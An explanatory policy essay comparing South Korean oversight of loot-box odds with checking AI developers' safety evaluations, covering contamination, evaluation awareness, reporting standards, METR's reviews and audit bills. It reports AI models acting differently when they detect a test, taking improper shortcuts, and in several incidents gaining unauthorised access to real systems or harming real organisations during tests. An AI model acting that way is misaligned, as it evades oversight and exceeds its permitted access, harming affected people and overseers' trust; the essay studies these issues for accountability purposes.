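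Automated checks can also pass bad work. METR (2026) asked four programmers who maintain three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the checks, and found that they would reject many of them. Grading errors can therefore make a score too low or too high, and the two kinds of error won't necessarily cancel out.

The other fault OpenAI found was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the questions or answers in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning mentioned a later release of the software, and that release contained a detail that the checks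 required but the problem description left out.

Outsiders can look for contamination without access to the training data. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two Claude models problems from a well-known collection and asked them to find the files that needed changing, first from the problem description alone and then with a list of file paths. They repeated the test on two less well-known collections of similar problems. A model that names the right file in a project it hasn't been shown may be remembering the answer, especially if it does much worse on the other collections.

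Contamination of a test of dangerous knowledge usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer mistake. But a contaminated test of good behaviour usually makes a model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned how to answer that test without learning to behave well elsewhere. A developer should therefore report how it checked for contamination and which way it might have moved the score.

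### The model tested and the model released

Developers sometimes test a version of a model that customers don't get, so that refusals don't hide its abilities. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, Anthropic says it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it uses in production. For a test of covert influence campaigns, it used a "helpful-only" variant with less safety training.

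Such results depend on which version of the model was tested. Without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. The product customers use probably blocks more of these requests, so someone who repeated the test on it could get a better result even though Anthropic had reported its own accurately.

Safeguards can also lower scores on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model, on Terminal-Bench because of its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. paddo also writes that a filter on the earlier Fable 5 was sending some of the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider testing Fable 5 was therefore partly testing Opus 4.8.

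Even a careful developer can mislabel which model version a result belongs to. In June 2026, two days after publishing the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that were labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also corrected the effort level reported for one of Fable's best results, a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a task.

Anthropic listed these changes at the front of the card. It did the same for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding that the model had solved some web research questions in unintended ways. The best single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and Anthropic explained that it had marked three more answers wrong without rerunning the test. The difference is trivial, but a reader who saved the old figure can see why it changed.

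### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test. A loot box would give regulators better odds only if the company programmed it to, but a model can learn to detect tests without any developer intending it. An accurate result may therefore describe only how the model behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

It now seems common for models to notice that they are being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to review conversations from its automated behaviour tests. In 43% of them, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour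 changed, or in which direction. This is a good objection because a model that notices a test could become more careful or take the task less seriously.

A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a test that tempted them to take an improper shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that it was a benchmark. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single, rather obvious situation, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

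If a developer ran only the second version, it could truthfully publish 7%, even though the rate customers experience might be closer to 34%. The developer could reduce this risk by running the same test with more and with fewer signs that it is a test, and publishing both results. The model may recognise the test in both versions, so this wouldn't remove the risk, but a large difference would give readers a reason not to trust the lower figure.

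### What has to accompany a score

Each of these problems leads to a detail that a developer needs to publish. McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard already asks for many of them in chemical and biological evaluations, and most apply to any test:

- **The model:** the exact version, its effort level, and which safeguards were on.
- **The test:** its name and version, how many questions it contains, and which ones the developer left out.
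- **The setup:** the prompt, tools, scaffold, computing resources and limits.
- **The attempts:** how many the model had at each task, and whether the score is an average or counts any success.
- **The grading:** who or what marked the answers, and how often the marking is known to be wrong.
- **The result:** the number of successes as well as the percentage, with a suitable margin of error.
- **The checks:** what the developer did to look for contamination and test recognition, and what it found.
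- **The other runs:** every other run of the same test on that model, including failed ones, and any later corrections.

The last item prevents a developer from running a test ten times and publishing the most convenient result. An entry in a system card could then read: "The release version, with safeguards off, solved 30 of 50 tasks on its first attempt (60%, 95% interval 46% to 72%). With 20 attempts, it solved 41. Two earlier runs with a shorter prompt solved 24 and 27. We found errors in two tasks and counted both as failures." A reader learns far more from these four sentences than from "60%" alone.

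Outsiders can judge a score from these details, but they also need the questions to repeat the test. But publishing the questions makes contamination more likely. OpenAI responded to the failure of SWE-bench Verified by investing in privately written tests, which outsiders can't repeat unless someone gives them the questions.

A developer could partly resolve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Outsiders still couldn't see the questions, but an inspector who later received the file could confirm that it was the one the developer had used. The developer could also publish old questions when it replaced them.

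### Whether evaluations are too uncertain for a legal duty

A developer might reasonably object that a law against false figures makes sense for drop rates but not for evaluations. If a different scaffold can change a score by 15 points, a regulator has no true score to compare with the published one. Honest developers could face penalties because someone else got a higher result.

What a score implies about the model is uncertain, but what the developer ran and found is as definite as a drop rate. Whether the model solved 30 of 50 tasks with its safeguards off, and whether the developer ran the test three times or ten, are matters of fact. A law can require the developer to report these facts truthfully, and a regulator can check the report against the logs of each run, much as it would check a game company's server logs. California could extend its five-year rule on keeping unredacted documents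 to cover the evaluation logs.

Under such a law, a developer would be liable for saying that its model had 20 attempts when it had one, or for leaving out a run that the law required it to list. It wouldn't be liable just because outsiders later got better answers from the model. The good-faith exception in SB 53 would still be useful for conclusions that depend on judgement, such as "this model does not provide significant help to an attacker".

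The law would have to require developers to give the account. If it only punished false accounts, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to publish fewer numbers, because "below our threshold" is much harder to prove false than "30 of 50". The case against Nexon has likewise been harder to prove because the company stayed silent about its cubes.

A developer could accurately report a poor test, such as one that gives its model a single attempt at each of 20 badly chosen tasks. The law wouldn't make the result informative, but if the model failed all 20, readers could see that this is compatible with a success rate of 16% and that the developer never gave the model a second attempt.

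## Who checks the figures

In South Korea, two regulators, a complaints centre and players all check loot box odds. The KFTC is usually the one that establishes that a published figure was false. Nobody yet has that role for AI in the United States. Most outsiders who check a developer's safety results do so with the developer's permission and on terms it accepted. When the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk from its models in October 2026, it agreed that the risk was low, but mostly for a reason that will stop applying as models improve.

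### How South Korea divides the work

GRAC, the game regulator, had 27 of its 99 staff monitoring loot boxes in 2025, according to Min-ho. They look for odds that are missing, in the wrong place or in the wrong form. GRAC averaged 1,280 checks a month for most of that year, so each monitor would have made about 47, or a little over two per working day. At that pace, a monitor has time to open a game's purchase screens and read its tables, but far too little time to make the 18,000 draws needed to tell a 1% drop rate from a 0.8% one.

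A monitor can prove that some disclosures are defective from the published table alone, such as when it gives one figure for a whole grade of items or its probabilities add up to 95%. But a table that lists a 1% chance looks the same whether the software applies 1% or zero. Min-ho explains that regulators have to examine the game's code to find out, which takes specialist staff and a lot of time, especially where the odds depend on what the player has done.

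The KFTC can go further because it investigates the company as well as the game. Its power comes from consumer law, which Shin & Kim describe as independent of the game law that GRAC applies. In the MapleStory case, it had Nexon's internal documents. It also doesn't have to prove a motive when the published odds are false, such as when the table lists 1% and the software sets zero. The facts alone were enough for it to fine the company that had hidden a condition on its odds for about five years, although the company denied intent or negligence.

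The drawback is speed. The KFTC took almost three years to get from opening the MapleStory investigation to announcing the fine.

GRAC opened a relief centre for players on 27 February 2026, and intends it to investigate random items as well as mediate disputes. The Korean journalist 문 reported that the centre received 609 complaints in its first three months, though only three cases of suspected false odds were under way in June. A single complaint doesn't prove anything, but investigators can use repeated complaints about the same item to decide what to check first.

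Players have found some of the most important anomalies, including the attack speed error in MapleStory: Idle RPG. They can show that a figure is false when the discrepancy is large or the effect is visible on screen. They usually can't show when the error began, whom it affected or whether the company knew. Those facts are in the company's records, so in practice the KFTC establishes them after players notice a false figure.

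### Nexon's public monitor

In December 2021, after the dispute over cubes, Nexon tried another kind of check by opening a website, Nexon Now, where players can compare the published odds of certain items with the results of actual draws. Like server logs, the website can cover every draw, but its weakness is that Nexon supplies both the odds and the results.

Suppose a company publishes a drop rate of 1%, but the real rate is 0.8%. In 10 million draws, players win 80,000 times. The company could make its monitor show 1% by leaving out two million losing draws. If the monitor shows only totals, no player can tell that draws are missing.

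If players could also look up their own draws, this trick would fail quickly. About a fifth of all losing draws would be missing, so a player who looked up 20 of their own losing draws would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But the company could instead add about 20,000 wins by players who don't exist. No real player's draws would be missing, so someone would have to catch this by matching the wins to real accounts, which only the company or an investigator with access to its records could do.

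A monitor like this is therefore quite good at catching honest mistakes, since staff and players can both see when the software doesn't match the table. It offers much less protection against a company willing to falsify the monitor too.

System cards have the same weakness, because the developer runs most of the tests, keeps the logs and writes the report.

### What there is to check in an AI report

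Checking an AI safety report can mean three different things. The easiest is to confirm that the report exists, appeared on time and contains the required summaries. This requires only web access and the text of the law, and GRAC's monitors do roughly the same for loot boxes.

Checking that the report matches the developer's records is harder. If a developer reports in a system card that a model solved 30 of 50 tasks, the checker counts the solved tasks in the logs. The counting is simple, but the checker also has to know that the logs are complete, which even the developer may not know.

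Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a gap in the company's own search that it found while preparing for an outside check. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyberattack tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the open internet, and reported three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them. METR had not yet reported anything about the gap.

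Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reviewing the flagged transcripts at one minute each would take a person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic probably had to use an AI model. But this meant relying on Claude to report what other copies of Claude had done.

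An outside checker would face the same problem. Random sampling works well for a test score, because a few hundred graded answers will show whether the grading is roughly right, but it is likely to miss rare incidents. If four of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts contained an incident, a random sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.4% chance of including any. The checker would have to search the transcripts with an AI model, preferably from another developer, or know where to look.

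The hardest task is to check whether the evaluation supports the conclusion. A report can claim too much even if all its figures are accurate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. The dispute was about the argument, so confirming that the report matched the logs would not have settled it. METR (2026) later published an updated version of the review and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the two had discussed.

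Loot box regulators hardly need this last kind of check. If the software really applies a 1% drop rate, the figure doesn't have to predict anything else. But a virology score matters only because of what it implies about the model's ability to help an attacker.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The closest outside check on any AI developer is probably METR's work at Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators who can publish their reasoned conclusions.

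Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but METR may then disclose that Anthropic required redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

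That is a plausible reason, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they can't judge whether METR interpreted the redacted evidence correctly, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then. A company can therefore honestly state that a model is below a threshold, and someone who has seen the private evidence can still dispute it.

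Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI announced its own arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in mid-November 2026. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Even a short delay could matter if it means a bad result comes out after a model's release instead of before it.

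| Checker | What it sees | What the company can do about publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's team at Anthropic | Much of what an employee sees | Require some redactions, but not veto the report |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Material within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request a delay |
| KFTC, investigating a game company | Company records | Challenge the finding in court |

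Government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network, asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI staff had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and did things that affected real people and organisations.

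AISI published this on 4 August 2026, more than 11 weeks before Anthropic published its own analysis. An institute that runs its own tests has a great advantage over one that reads the developer's report, because it doesn't have to wonder whether the developer left anything out. But it learns only about the tests it runs, so AISI can't tell from its 43 runs whether the figures in Anthropic's system card match Anthropic's logs.

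### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR published its most detailed public disagreement with a developer's safety case. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions.

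The review was relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to it before the new arrangement, so the reviewers did not have employee-like access. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic's case has several layers, so its conclusion can hold even if one layer turns out to be weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight main claims in the relevant section. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would presumably include working against the company without getting caught. Others are that the models are very unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone noticing, and that even if some were, Anthropic would have a fair chance of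 preventing the worst harm.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was also not confident that the assessment's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

A reviewer's reason for agreeing with a developer matters as much as the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance of being misaligned enough to try, and a 20% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.1%. If a later model is 80% likely to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1.6%. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily assume that the same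 finding would hold for next year's model.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. They led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So even if every statement in the public report was true, a careful reader would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring and had no way to find this out.

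This is the best evidence so far that a checker needs to see the unredacted version. Readers still have to trust METR's account of the effect the examples had, because the public can't see the examples.

METR's reviewers judged whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion. They worked only from the report and did not check it against Anthropic's records, so they would have had little chance of noticing a wrong figure. A KFTC investigator who relied on a game company's own summary of its odds would have the same problem. METR's later, high-access reviews are more like a KFTC investigation in this respect, although METR cannot impose fines.

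### Who must have an audit

SB 53 does not require an audit. A large developer has to summarise how much outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can comply by truthfully stating that none did.

In September 2026 California's governor signed laws that create a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The governor's office called these the first standards of their kind in the country (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). A registry should make it easier to find an auditor, but SB 53 still doesn't require frontier developers to hire one.

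From 2028, Illinois law requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, and the auditors will get the unredacted versions of the developers' published documents. An auditor could then see a case like the examples in Anthropic's report if the developer had included it in the document and redacted it for publication. If the developer had left it out from the start, the auditor would need the underlying records to find it.

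A bill introduced in California on 7 December 2026 would go further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill, AB 1, as a way to strengthen SB 53. Its main changes are:

- The state would assign evaluators to work inside each large frontier developer.
- Developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, as well as before release.
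- They would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition would expand to cover the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, for example to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

The bill would also change the definition of a large developer from a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue to one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A heavily funded start-up could therefore have embedded evaluators before it had a product or customers. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) also describes the bill as covering more companies than the current law.

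The most important difference from the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI is that the state would choose the evaluators, so a developer could not replace them if it disliked their report.

AB 1 is only a proposal. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody had formally introduced the draft by early December, but if Congress passed it as written, it could conflict with some of California's proposed testing requirements.

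### Why checking might have to be compulsory

The idea that disclosure needs a check is older than SB 53. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts published in 2025 at the governor's request, held that transparency alone is insufficient. *Trust but Verify*, by GovAI researchers and co-authors, traces SB 53's approach to that report and adds that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

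One argument for a legal duty is that a company can withdraw a voluntary check. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Anthropic would be embarrassed to break its public promises, but a company is most likely to want to break such promises when an evaluator has found something serious.

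A voluntary system also checks the wrong companies, because a developer with something to hide can decline. South Korea would have learned much less about loot boxes if the KFTC had investigated only companies that invited it. Outsiders may already know more about Anthropic and OpenAI than about any other developers, and they can't use those two companies' openness to judge a rival that refuses outside checks.

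Bauer-Kahan makes a similar argument about incidents. On her page about the ASSURE Act, she says it is unclear whether any incident of the past year, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for a report to the government. As a result, much of what the public knows about these incidents is what companies chose to disclose.

### Whether the claims are ready for an audit

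Cotra (2026), a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. A legal duty would not solve this problem, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure without learning whether the procedure works.

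An auditor of loot box odds can check a specific figure, such as 1%, but an auditor of AI might be given only a judgment, such as "we consider the risk low", and could add only a second opinion. A formal certificate might then mislead readers into thinking that someone had proved the claim.

Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate important questions about risk, as scientists would, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with nothing to gain from faster AI could join the debate. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, because they could see the evidence behind each judgement. Cotra accepts that this has limits, and notes that METR described the methods it used to investigate the Hugging Face incident but did not publish its prompts or code.

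This is a strong argument against relying on audits of conclusions, but it applies much less to audits of records, which check definite facts such as how many attempts a model had. A law could start by requiring audits of those facts and leave the judgement about overall risk to published reviews like METR's.

### Too few auditors, and too close to the companies

A common objection to compulsory audits is that few people are qualified to do them. METR has a team inside Anthropic, an agreement with OpenAI and a series of reviews to write. Gyges considers METR understaffed for the Anthropic work alone. If ten developers each needed a team of six, the industry would need 60 people who understand frontier models well enough to notice when an evaluation has gone wrong and who would turn down the salaries that developers offer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face,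 stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

The field is also small, and people change jobs within it. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives SB 53 reports.

Auditors are scarce, but mainly for the work of judging conclusions. Comparing a published score with the logs is closer to ordinary auditing, and a competent software engineer could learn to do it in weeks. South Korea divides the work in a similar way, with monitors reading the screens and the KFTC handling harder investigations. A legal duty with a set date, like the one in Illinois, also gives people a reason to train for the work. Without one, an organisation that hired 60 auditors would have no assurance that any developer would use them.

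Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. A harsh report could cost it $10 million, while a lenient one will probably cost it nothing unless something goes badly wrong. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially, which rules out the most obvious conflicts.

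Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that by this standard METR might have to step aside.

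METR has said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, that the August report was far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and that Anthropic might have crossed one of its own thresholds. A captured evaluator would be very unlikely to have published these criticisms. However, nobody can compare them with what an evaluator with no ties to Anthropic would have written after seeing the same evidence.

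If the state assigned the evaluators, as AB 1 proposes, they would have less reason to please the developer. The state would still have to hire from the same small field, so the social ties would remain. It could reduce that problem by having a second team re-examine a few randomly chosen reviews each year with the unredacted evidence, so that evaluators would know somebody might check their work.

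### Security and cost

Giving more people access creates more ways for secrets to leak. An embedded evaluator may see training methods that a competitor would pay for, or unpublished details of how a model could help an attacker. To address this risk, Anthropic has METR's team work on Anthropic's equipment, so it can control and record what they open. A state evaluator could work the same way.

Tests have caused more visible trouble than leaks. In the AISI case, a government body's own test led a model to affect real people and organisations, and AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default. The four incidents that Anthropic reported all happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose setup was connected to the internet by mistake. These are good reasons to restrict who may run dangerous tests, but weak reasons to stop anyone reading the records afterwards, since an auditor can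 count results in a log without running the model.

Evaluators' salaries are a fairly small expense for a large company. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, a team of ten costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of research spending for a developer that spends $10 billion, but 5%, a real burden, for one that only just meets AB 1's threshold of $100 million. The state could sensibly assign two evaluators to the smaller developer and ten or more to the larger one.

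Delaying a model that would earn $5 billion a year by one week could cost nearly 20 times as much as the team does in a year, so it matters whether an audit has to finish before release. An annual audit doesn't delay any particular model, but it may reveal that a result was false many months after people have relied on it. Embedded evaluators can avoid much of this trade-off because they can read the logs while the developer is still running the tests.
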